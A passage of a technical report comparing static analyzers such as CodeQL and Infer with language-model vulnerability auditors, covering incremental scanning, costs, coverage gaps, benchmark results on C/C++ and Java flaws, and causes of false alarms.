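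*Scalable Thread-Safety Analysis of Java Classes with CodeQL* (2025) ran a small set of queries on Java repositories and found that query time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines. The queries took less than two minutes on repositories of up to 200,000 lines and 444 seconds on one with 20 million. CodeQL's default suite has hundreds of queries, so a normal scan of a program that size would probably take much longer.

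Memory needs also grow with the size of the codebase. GitHub's *Recommended hardware resources for running CodeQL* suggests 8 GB of RAM and two cores for fewer than 100,000 lines of code, 16 GB and four or eight cores for up to a million, and at least 64 GB and eight cores above that.

### Scanning only what changed

GitHub has been speeding up CodeQL on pull requests since May 2025. The first version, described in *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025), restricted the analysis to new or changed code and didn't cover C or C++. GitHub added C and C++ four months later, but *Incremental security analysis with CodeQL is now available for all languages* (2025) reports a speedup of only about 5% for those languages.

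In 2026, GitHub also stopped rebuilding the database for every pull request. *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* explains the method, called *overlay analysis*. After each merge, CodeQL builds a full database of the main branch and stores it along with intermediate results. For a pull request, it loads the stored database, compares file fingerprints to find the changed files, and extracts only those. The queries then run on the combined database, so they can still follow data from changed code into unchanged code.

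GitHub introduced overlays for five languages in March, after measuring them on more than 100,000 repositories (GitHub, 2026). Among repositories whose full scan took more than seven minutes, the average time saved ranged from 8% for C# to 70% for JavaScript and Python. C and C++ followed in June, with average savings of 17% when the full scan took up to three minutes, 34% when it took between three and seven, and 46% when it took longer (GitHub, 2026). A 46% saving makes a scan less than twice as fast, while GitHub's documentation advertises scans "up to 10x" faster.

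On GitHub's own service, the savings apply only to the default query suite. The type-confusion rule is in the extended suites, so a team that wants it needs a full scan of every change. Overlays also work only if CodeQL extracts the code without monitoring a build. For C and C++, it then has to infer the compiler settings and can't analyze files that the build generates. If no stored database is available, for instance after a CodeQL upgrade, CodeQL runs a full scan.

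Another restriction affects cross-function flaws directly. On a pull request, CodeQL keeps an alert only if its main location or a related location is on an added or modified line. Suppose that a query did pair the release in `close_packet` with the read in `log_packet`. Both lines are old, and the only new line is the call in `read_packet`. The filter would drop the alert, and the flaw would surface only in a full scan of the main branch after the merge. (According to GitHub's 2025 announcement, incremental analysis did not change which alerts it reports, so pull requests probably had this blind spot before.)

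CodeQL would do better with the other edit, in which the agent adds the `delete[]` to `close_packet`. That line would be new, so an alert that listed it as a related location would pass the filter.

### Answering again after an edit

Researchers have tried to make re-analysis much faster than it is in Infer or CodeQL, so that it can run while someone types. *Demanded abstract interpretation* reuses earlier results and computes new ones only when someone asks for them. Stein, Chang and Sridharan (2021), in *Demanded Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)*, store the analysis as a graph of cells. Some cells hold program statements, others hold facts the analysis has derived about a point in the program, and edges record which cells depend on which.

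When the agent moves the call in `read_packet`, the method empties the cells that depend on the moved statement and keeps the rest. It computes nothing until someone asks about, for example, the state of memory at the end of the function, and then it refills only the cells needed to answer. Loops would make the graph circular, so the method adds cells for one pass through the loop at a time until two consecutive passes give the same result. Stein and colleagues prove that the answers match those of a full analysis from scratch.

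In experiments, the method answered 95% of questions within 1.2 seconds, less than a fifth of the time the next best configuration needed to answer as many. SUPA averaged 0.18 seconds per pointer question with its smaller budget, but it must repeat its first pass after an edit.

The test programs were small. Each one started empty and grew through 3,000 random insertions, of which 85% were single statements and the rest conditionals and loops. A finished program therefore had a few thousand lines, less than a hundredth of the average project in SecureVibeBench. The programs used a subset of JavaScript without recursion or calls through function pointers, and the analysis tracked relations between numbers rather than pointers. It also merged all callers. In a separate test on array-handling programs, a version that merged callers proved only 4 of 18 array accesses safe, while one that tracked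 two levels of calls proved all 85 safe. (The totals differ because the second version counts an access once per calling context.)

*Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (2022) describes a competing method and criticises an earlier evaluation, apparently this one, for using synthetic changes that each add a single statement, loop or conditional. Real edits also delete, move and rewrite code.

*Dynamic Dyck reachability* handles deletions as well. It represents a program as a graph of variables, with labels that work like parentheses. Storing a pointer in the field `buffer` opens a `buffer` parenthesis, and reading the field closes it. Two variables may refer to the same memory if a path between them has balanced parentheses.

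Krishna, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *On-The-Fly Static Analysis via Dynamic Bidirected Dyck Reachability*, use a version of reachability in which values can flow along every edge in both directions. This adds some connections that no run could produce, but it sorts the variables into groups, so a query only has to check whether two variables are in the same group. Adding a line can only merge groups, but deleting one may split them, which is harder to handle because the algorithm has to find which connections depended on it. Krishna and colleagues keep a simplified graph and use it to rebuild the affected groups, so each update takes time almost proportional to the number of variables, while a full recalculation can take time proportional to the square of that number.

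On a laptop, their updates were typically 100 to 1,000 times faster than the alternatives. The graphs came from standard Java benchmarks and had 899 to 51,356 nodes, compared with about 755,000 pointers in Emacs. Each update added or removed one randomly chosen edge, roughly one line of code. The alias test matched fields but not calls. This kind of graph also doesn't record the order of statements, so moving the call to `log_packet` would not change it, and a detector would need another analysis to find the flaw.

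### What a day of scans might cost

The average project in SecureVibeBench has 554,718 lines and the largest has 4,248,069. Published figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of scanning them after every change.

The only published cloud bill that seems usable for this kind of analysis comes from *Scaling Inter-procedural Dataflow Analysis on the Cloud* (2024). Its exhaustive alias analysis of Linux ran for about 22 minutes on 350 workers, used 4.3 TB of memory at its peak and cost around $15, or about one cent per gigabyte of memory per hour. At that rate, the 16 GB machine that GitHub recommends for the average project costs $0.16 an hour, and the 64 GB machine for the largest costs $0.64. For the Infer runs, the estimate assumes a 32-core server with 256 GB at $2.56 an hour.

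Infer's median speed across the 23 projects was about 9,300 lines a second, on OpenSSL, and its slowest was on gpac. CodeQL has no published speed per line for C or C++, so the estimate assumes that a full scan of the average project takes between seven minutes, the threshold for GitHub's slowest group, and an hour. For the largest project, the estimate scales that time in proportion to size, as the Java measurements suggest. For scans of changed code, it subtracts 46%.

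| Scan | 554,718 lines | 4,248,069 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Infer, full, middle speed | 1 min, $0.04 | 8 min, $0.32 |
| Infer, full, slowest speed | 27 min, $1.17 | 3.5 hours, $8.95 |
| CodeQL, full | 7–60 min, $0.02–$0.16 | 54 min–7.7 hours, $0.57–$4.90 |
| CodeQL, changed code | 4–32 min, $0.01–$0.09 | 29 min–4.1 hours, $0.31–$2.65 |

If agents propose 100 changes a day, full CodeQL scans would cost $2–$16 a day for the average project and $57–$490 for the largest. Scanning only the changed code would lower this to $1–$9 for the average project and $31–$265 for the largest. Full Infer scans at the middle speed would cost about $4 for the average project and $32 for the largest. There is no recent figure for Infer on single changes, but those scans shouldn't cost more than full scans of the same code.

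These figures could be off by several times. The CodeQL times are assumptions, the price dates from 2024, and services that rent ready-made build machines by the minute usually charge more than the bare machine costs. An agent may also need several scans before its change passes. The estimate leaves out licences, database storage, and language-model auditors.

Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an average-sized project. Ten minutes spent on a false alarm by an engineer paid $60 an hour costs $10, more than any single scan in the table. Delay is a bigger problem for the largest project, where a change could wait hours for its result. At 100 changes a day, full CodeQL scans would keep 4 to 32 machines busy around the clock.

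An exhaustive analysis can be far more expensive. The $15 cloud run computed aliases for all of Linux, whereas Infer's 10-minute search for endless loops in the kernel would cost about $0.45 at the assumed price. Re-analyzing Linux after a change still took the cloud system an average of 10 minutes with 270 workers and 3.3 TB of memory, which would cost about $5 if the price scales with workers and minutes. For the much smaller web server httpd, incremental analysis cut both time and cost by three quarters.

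### Code that the scan never reaches

A scan that takes little compute isn't very useful if it skips the code that matters. Analyzers can skip code in large C and C++ projects for many reasons, the first being that the project doesn't build. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to compile large numbers of real C and C++ projects reliably, so they tested their CodeQL queries partly on artificial programs.

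*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) counted the failures when CodeQL scanned vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ projects spanning about a decade. Two older CodeQL releases, from 2021 and 2024, had 676 failed scans, including 282 in which CodeQL could not create the database. One version of the emulator QEMU failed after 4.6 seconds, before any query had started, although an earlier version had worked.

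The other 394 failures were time-outs. Upgrading CodeQL did not reliably help, because the newer release failed on 281 targets that the older one had completed, and 277 of those failures were time-outs. The records don't include memory use or machine load, so the cause is unknown. A failed scan raises no alarms, so a team that looks only at alarms could mistake it for a clean one. Researchers can wait longer for a scan than code reviewers can, and Wang and colleagues allowed 12 hours for each query.

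Libraries without source code are another gap. Krogstie, Själander and colleagues, in *PIP*, point out that most C programs are incomplete because they depend on external libraries or system calls. An analyzer can use a hand-written summary of each library function, if someone has written one. Otherwise it has to guess, which can cause misses or false alarms. Vanegue and colleagues attribute some of their false alarms to library functions that Infer couldn't analyze, and say that adding summaries by hand removes many of these alarms.

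In the message program, `receive` is a library call that gets the address of the 512-byte array. The library might keep that address and write to the array later. PIP therefore tracks which memory has *escaped*, meaning that outside code could reach it. It assumes that a pointer from a library may refer to any escaped object, but to no object in the program that hasn't escaped. This guarantees that the analysis misses no possible target, though it can't determine what the library does with the array. Krogstie and colleagues tested PIP on 3,659 C files, where it gave 40% fewer "may be the same memory" answers than the simple alias check in the LLVM compiler.

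Calls through function pointers can hide whole regions of a program from an analyzer. If `route` called `render` through a pointer, an analyzer that could not resolve the pointer would find no caller for `render`, and a search back from the cast would end there. Analyzers commonly match each pointer with functions of the same type, and more refined versions also check the types of the structures that hold the pointer. Du, Kemerlis and colleagues (2026) tested five of these refined analyses and found many calls whose set of targets was incomplete or empty. Compiler optimisations also made all five miss real targets. The summary of their study gives no counts, so I can't tell from it how much code an analyzer would miss.

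The last group of gaps comes from limits the designers choose, such as Infer's loop limit. By default, Pulse∞ follows a loop three times. Vanegue and colleagues tested higher settings on OpenSSL.

| Passes through each loop | Alerts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1 min 26 s |
| 10 | 21 | 1 min 37 s |
| 20 | 27 | 2 min 37 s |

On a set of small test programs, three passes found 14 of the 15 bugs that 20 passes found, so Vanegue and colleagues called the gain from a higher limit moderate. On OpenSSL, the higher limit more than doubled the number of alerts, but they don't say how many of the 15 additional alerts were bugs. Infer drops the paths beyond its limit, so a low limit makes it miss bugs rather than raise extra false alarms, as SUPA does when its budget is low.

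Limits on call depth matter most for cross-function flaws. Infer once found a null pointer in OpenSSL that originated four calls below the function that used it, and printed a 61-step explanation. An analyzer that followed only three calls would not have reached the pointer's source. Infer needs no such limit because each summary already includes the effects of the functions further down. Pulse-X, an earlier memory-error detector that also uses summaries, found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL that OpenSSL's developers confirmed, according to Le and Raad (2022).

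## Static analyzers and language-model auditors on the same projects

Infer and CodeQL have gaps where a project doesn't build or where nobody has specified how a library function behaves. A language model can read source code without a build or hand-written rules, so it might cover some of those gaps. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* by running both kinds of tool on the same code.

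The researchers compared eleven tools. Four are conventional analyzers: CodeQL, Semgrep, the Clang Static Analyzer for C and C++, and SpotBugs, which examines compiled Java. Two are general coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other five are research tools built around a language model, and they ran each with its original model and again with GPT-5.4.

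### Known flaws

The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ flaws were use-after-frees, uses of null pointers, and memory leaks, in which a program never releases memory it has finished with. The study did not cover type confusion. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each tool found. The research tools' figures are from their GPT-5.4 runs.

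| Tool | Leaks (50) | Use-after-free (25) | Null pointers (35) | All (110) | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34 | 10 | 22 | 66 | 163 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 9 | 16 | 65 | 244 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 1,131 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 78 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| KNighter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents found about 60% of these flaws, and CodeQL found 14%. CodeQL's result is well below the 60% that CodeQL and Joern flagged in CASE-Bench. Only the agents found any use-after-frees, and they missed most of them. On the Java flaws, Claude Code found 82%, Codex 64%, and CodeQL and SpotBugs about 15% each.

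Some of these flaws, or their fixes, may have been in the models' training data. The team read the agents' session logs and found no sign that the agents relied on vulnerability records, but a model can reproduce a fix from its training data without the logs showing it. The team also ran each model-based tool only once per configuration.

Both agents missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines. A function allocated a message with `nlmsg_new`, the project's own allocator, and returned early on one path without releasing it. The agents searched the file for names that looked like allocation functions but missed `nlmsg_new`. In general, the flaws they missed were in larger files than the flaws they found.

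To measure how much such names matter, the team gave four of the tools a correct list of each project's allocation and release functions and repeated the test on the 50 leaks. The number of leaks found rose from 3 to 28 for CodeQL, 0 to 24 for RepoAudit, 34 to 45 for Codex and 40 to 48 for Claude Code. Missing facts about the project therefore explain about half of the leaks CodeQL first missed. Many of its remaining misses occurred because its queries assume that once a program stores a pointer in a field or a global variable, some other code will release the memory.

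### Twenty-four current projects

Testing on known flaws doesn't measure how many false alarms a team would have to read, so Li and colleagues scanned recent versions of 24 projects and modules, each for one kind of flaw. These included five parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. When a tool raised more than 300 warnings on a project, they sampled 300.

| Tool | Warnings | Examined | Judged real | Average cost per project | Average minutes per project |
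|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44 | 44 | 35 | $5.38 | 15 |
| Claude Code | 131 | 131 | 28 | $9.67 | 13 |
| CodeQL | 6,874 | 829 | 125 | none for models | 21 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 345 | 50 | none for models | 61 |
| Semgrep | 369 | 369 | 24 | none for models | under 1 |
| RepoAudit | 453 | 414 | 19 | $85.15 | 197 |
| KNighter | 270 | 270 | 12 | $2.36 | 105 |

Codex's warnings were right 80% of the time and Claude Code's 21%. Codex used its tools (such as searching or opening files) 32 times per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. The total cost per real flaw was about $3.70 for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code.

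Li and colleagues had Codex label all 6,442 sampled warnings, including its own, as real or false. They then checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. The hand check included up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project, which covered every warning Codex had raised, so the 80% probably doesn't come from Codex favouring its own work.

Despite its low precision, CodeQL produced the most real warnings in the table, at 125. Of these, 72 came from a sample of 300 on the multimedia project gpac, where it raised 6,345 warnings about null pointers. If the sample is typical, around 1,500 of those warnings were correct, while Codex reported four flaws there. Most of CodeQL's other warnings were false because gpac's own functions guarantee that the pointer isn't null. A developer would have to read about four warnings to find each real flaw, and many of the real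 ones may be minor.

The agents cost more than a conventional scan, which typically costs cents, but far less than the most expensive tools. Codex processed an average of 2 million tokens per project. RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 processed 21 million, and one project cost $566. RepoAudit's most expensive project with its original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $1,248. LLMDFA, a research tool that follows every path from every starting point it finds, averaged 25 hours per Java project even with GPT-5.4.

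Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with newer models. Researchers have tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna on narrower jobs, described below.

### Why the alarms were false

The team sorted all 5,896 false alarms by cause. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours working out the categories from 355 warnings, and Codex then labelled the rest. A manual check of 425 labels found 88% agreement.

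In 3,734 cases (63.33%), the tool misjudged a *program point* by treating harmless code as a place where a flaw could start or do damage. IRIS, for example, asks a model which Java methods are dangerous and has CodeQL trace data to them. The model listed `Map.put()` as dangerous, although it only stores a value in a table.

In 861 cases (14.60%), the tool had *truncated interprocedural context*, meaning that it stopped following the code before it reached the function that would have settled the question. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because the function `create_cache` allocates memory for a pool and can return early without releasing it. But when that happens, its caller, `zs_create_pool`, calls `zs_destroy_pool`, which releases the memory. Claude Code had not connected the early return to this clean-up.

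These overall shares are a poor guide to any single tool. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the false alarms, and 88% of those were misjudged program points. Without that run, the overall share of misjudged points falls from 63% to 52%. For CodeQL, misjudged points accounted for only 16% of false alarms. The leading cause was truncated context at 36%, followed by paths the program could never take at 20%.

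The 14.60% probably also undercounts the false alarms with truncated context. The labellers gave each false alarm one cause and checked for misjudged points first, so they counted a warning with both faults only under misjudged points.

Models also made mistakes that a compiler would rule out. Vim has two functions called `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar`, one for the Haiku operating system and one for Windows, and no build contains both. A model matched the first of two consecutive calls to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version.

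### RepoAudit: one function at a time

RepoAudit applies the demand-driven idea from the pointer analyses but uses a language model instead of a solver. In an early experiment that led to this design, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five functions containing one null-pointer bug, all in one prompt, and it flagged almost every pointer as possibly null. When they asked about a single function, it could usually identify where a pointer led and which paths were possible.

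On the use-after-free in the message program, the method would work like this.

1. The *initiator* looks for starting points. For this kind of flaw they are releases, such as the `delete[]` in `close_packet`.
2. The *explorer* shows the model `close_packet` and asks where the released address can go. It remains in a field of the caller's message, so the explorer moves to the caller, `read_packet`.
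3. The model should see that `read_packet` passes the same message to `log_packet`, which becomes the next function to read. There it finds the late use.
4. The *validator* checks that the steps can happen in this order and that the conditions along the path can all be true at once.

RepoAudit stores each answer in memory and can reuse it in later steps. It doesn't need a build, and it never has to open `render`. But its errors are less predictable than SUPA's false alarms. If the model misreads a function, it can report a path that doesn't exist or miss a real one, and nothing in the method limits which error it makes.

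RepoAudit's designers tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines. Of its 51 warnings, 40 were real (78% precision), and each project took an average of 26 minutes and cost $2.54. Infer found seven real bugs in the same projects with two false alarms. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 or o3-mini, RepoAudit's precision was between 82% and 88%. It also found 185 new bugs in ten other repositories, and developers confirmed or fixed 174 of them.

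Li and colleagues got very different results with RepoAudit. It found none of their 110 C and C++ flaws using its original model and two using GPT-5.4, and about 95% of the GPT-5.4 warnings on current projects were false. Auditing a project with the original model cost $172.77 on average, 68 times the designers' figure, although the projects were only about four times as large. Each suspicious value starts its own search, so the cost probably depends more on the number of these values than on the number of lines of code.

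RepoAudit missed leaks partly because it recognizes only common allocation and release functions. Even with a full list of the functions, it missed 26 of the 50 leaks, mainly because it requires the model to describe paths in a fixed format, and the descriptions were often incomplete or impossible for the next step to parse. Codex, running the same model, GPT-5.4, without that format, missed five.

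Such a gap between a tool's first evaluation and a later one is hard to detect in most of this field, because few tools get a second evaluation. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* counted 125 benchmarks that analyzer designers had built themselves, and benchmarks made of real projects most often contained 5 to 24 projects. Of the 246 papers surveyed, only 43 reported precision and 39 reported recall. The survey found 65 comparisons with other tools, and CodeQL appeared in three papers. Limitations were not discussed in 147 papers.

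Few of the surveyed papers also show that their findings matter. Only 11.8% reported a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and 18.3% reported one that developers had confirmed or that had an entry in the public vulnerability list. The survey covers papers up to the end of 2024, so it includes little about model-based tools. By the survey's standards, RepoAudit's 174 confirmed or fixed bugs are unusually good evidence, and so is a test of eleven tools on the same 265 flaws.

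### Callers and callees in the prompt

RepoAudit chooses which functions the model reads. Lira and colleagues used a simpler approach, adding all of a function's direct callers or callees to the prompt. They tested four models on functions from 509 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. The table shows the share of vulnerable functions each model recognised.

| Model | Function alone | With callees | With callers |
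|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.7% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.6% | 54.0% | 69.2% |

The columns cover different functions because many functions had no callers or callees in the data. On functions that appeared in both conditions, three of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference. GPT-4.1 mini did worse with callees than with the function alone or with callers, and GPT-5 mini did worse with callers than with the function alone. Adding callers or callees never reliably improved results over the function alone.

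Adding callees or callers to the prompt roughly doubled its average length for a C function, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers. Even so, the most expensive model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $7.23 for 909 answers, or less than a cent each.

This experiment tested only vulnerable functions, so it couldn't show whether adding code from other functions reduces false alarms, which is the main benefit the extra code might bring. In such a test, more code mostly gives a model more chances to find something that looks like a safeguard.

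Lira and colleagues scored the models' explanations for 251 functions, each shown to the models without its surrounding code. Of the 986 usable explanations, 928 named the right kind of flaw, place and cause. Risse and colleagues, however, had found that none of their 151 flaws could be confirmed from the function's own code. A model may be flagging a risky line without information about whether the function's callers make it safe, or it may have memorized the published report.

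### Checkers written by a model

A model can also write a rule for a conventional analyzer to run. KNighter gives the model a past security fix and prompts it to write a Clang Static Analyzer checker that would have caught the flaw. One checker can scan any amount of code, so the cost of using the model is mostly fixed.

Li and colleagues generated checkers from the 18 fixes that KNighter's designers had used. The checkers caught none of the 110 known C and C++ flaws, and 258 of the 270 warnings they raised on current projects with GPT-5.4 were false. They covered few release functions besides the kernel's `kfree`, and they included details of the original patch that other instances of the flaw didn't share.

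Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, tried to repair such checkers. One checker came from a fix to a Linux graphics driver, where a loop over an array reads both `links[i]` and `links[i + 1]`. The old loop ran through the last entry, so the second read went one past the end, and the fix stopped the loop one step earlier. KNighter's checker warned about the fixed code too, because it looked for any read at `i + 1` without an `if` to protect it. The new tool, SemWeaver, gave the editing model the analyzer's own record of the loop. The revised checker compares the highest index with the length of the array and warns only about the old version.

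Of 39 KNighter checkers for Linux flaws, 15 initially warned about both the vulnerable and the repaired code, and 24 warned about neither. GPT-6-Luna then edited the checkers in three ways.

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged (39) | Checkers that flagged only the vulnerable version | Warnings on repaired code | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNighter's own repair loop | 15 | 2 | 69 | 0.448 |
| SemWeaver with analyzer evidence | 23 | 5 | 123 | 0.575 |
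| SemWeaver without it | 21 | 8 | 68 | 0.575 |

SemWeaver flagged eight more vulnerable versions than KNighter's loop, but the analyzer evidence accounts for little of that gain. Without this evidence, SemWeaver had the same F1 and separated more pairs of old and new code. The larger difference is that SemWeaver, unlike KNighter's loop, edits checkers that report nothing.

The extra coverage came with more warnings on repaired code, which rose from 69 to 123. Of those 123, 73 came from one checker whose rule the model had made too broad. A warning on the vulnerable version can also be about the wrong flaw. One checker warned about a failed allocation when the patch had fixed a leak. In a smaller test on 12 of the checkers, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash had average F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.56 for GPT-6-Luna, but each model's results varied between runs. These tests cover only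 the files related to each patch, so they don't measure how many new flaws the checkers would find.

### Library facts for pointer analysis

The leak experiment gave the tools a perfect list of allocation functions. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Pointer Analysis With LLM-Enhanced Allocation Function Detection*, used a language model to help build such a list. C programmers often wrap `malloc` in another function. The command shell bash, for example, calls its wrapper `xmalloc` in 755 places and calls `malloc` directly in 42. A pointer analysis that doesn't distinguish callers treats all memory allocated through `xmalloc` as one object, so it concludes that hundreds of unrelated pointers may refer to the same memory.

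CAFD uses ordinary value-flow analysis to find simple wrappers around memory allocators, and a language model to judge functions that do more than allocate. Pointer analysis can then treat each call to a function it identifies as a separate allocation. Across 17 C projects, CAFD found more than 700 such functions. The pointer analysis then distinguished 38 times as many heap objects, and the sets of pointers that might share memory shrank by 41.5%, while running time rose to 1.4 times the original. A bug detector using the results found 29 more real memory bugs.

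Wrongly approving a function could hide a flaw. For example, the web server nginx has a function that allocates memory and records it in a pool, which the program later releases all at once. If the model mistook this function for a plain allocator, the analysis would lose the pool's pointer to that memory and could miss a use-after-free. CAFD is meant to reject such functions.

CAFD might help with the custom allocators that TCD doesn't recognise, because CAFD builds on SVF, which also supplies TCD's value-flow edges. TCD would also need to know the type of each object, and Cheng and colleagues tested only C code.

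*Enhancing Semantic Understanding in Pointer Analysis using Large Language Models* (2025), from the same group, goes further and proposes having a model describe each function's effect on pointers in plain English. The paper has no measurements. To limit invented facts, it suggests checking the model's answers against the broader sets of possible targets from Andersen's analysis, which would catch a target the model made up but not a real one it left out.

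### Filtering the alarms

The most common combination leaves the analyzer unchanged and has a model discard its false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, the best methods removed 94% to 98% of false alarms at low cost. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) reports that its system's false-positive rate rose by 39% without the model's filter, and that recall fell by 14% without the step in which the model identifies sources and sinks. It also warns that misleading comments in the code could sway the model.

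*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that general coding agents can filter out most of an analyzer's false alarms but may suppress real vulnerabilities with them. A filter that deleted every warning would remove 100% of the false alarms, so the share removed means little without the number of real vulnerabilities kept.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports results for EVIDENT, which uses a language model to set up suspect code so that Eva, a static analyzer for C, can examine it. The test set had 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. That left 98 warnings and raised precision from 20% to 41%. Across four models, EVIDENT removed between 78 and 102 false alarms. Because the test had only 40 bugs, the true rate of lost bugs could still be as high as about 7%.

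Of the 57 false alarms that EVIDENT kept after examining them with GPT-5.5, 22 came from imprecise static analysis and 21 from called functions that the analysis had replaced with simplified stand-ins. Missing information about other functions therefore still caused false alarms after the model's review. If EVIDENT worked equally well on CodeQL's sampled C and C++ warnings from the project-scale study, and removed no real ones, their precision would rise from 14% to about 31%.
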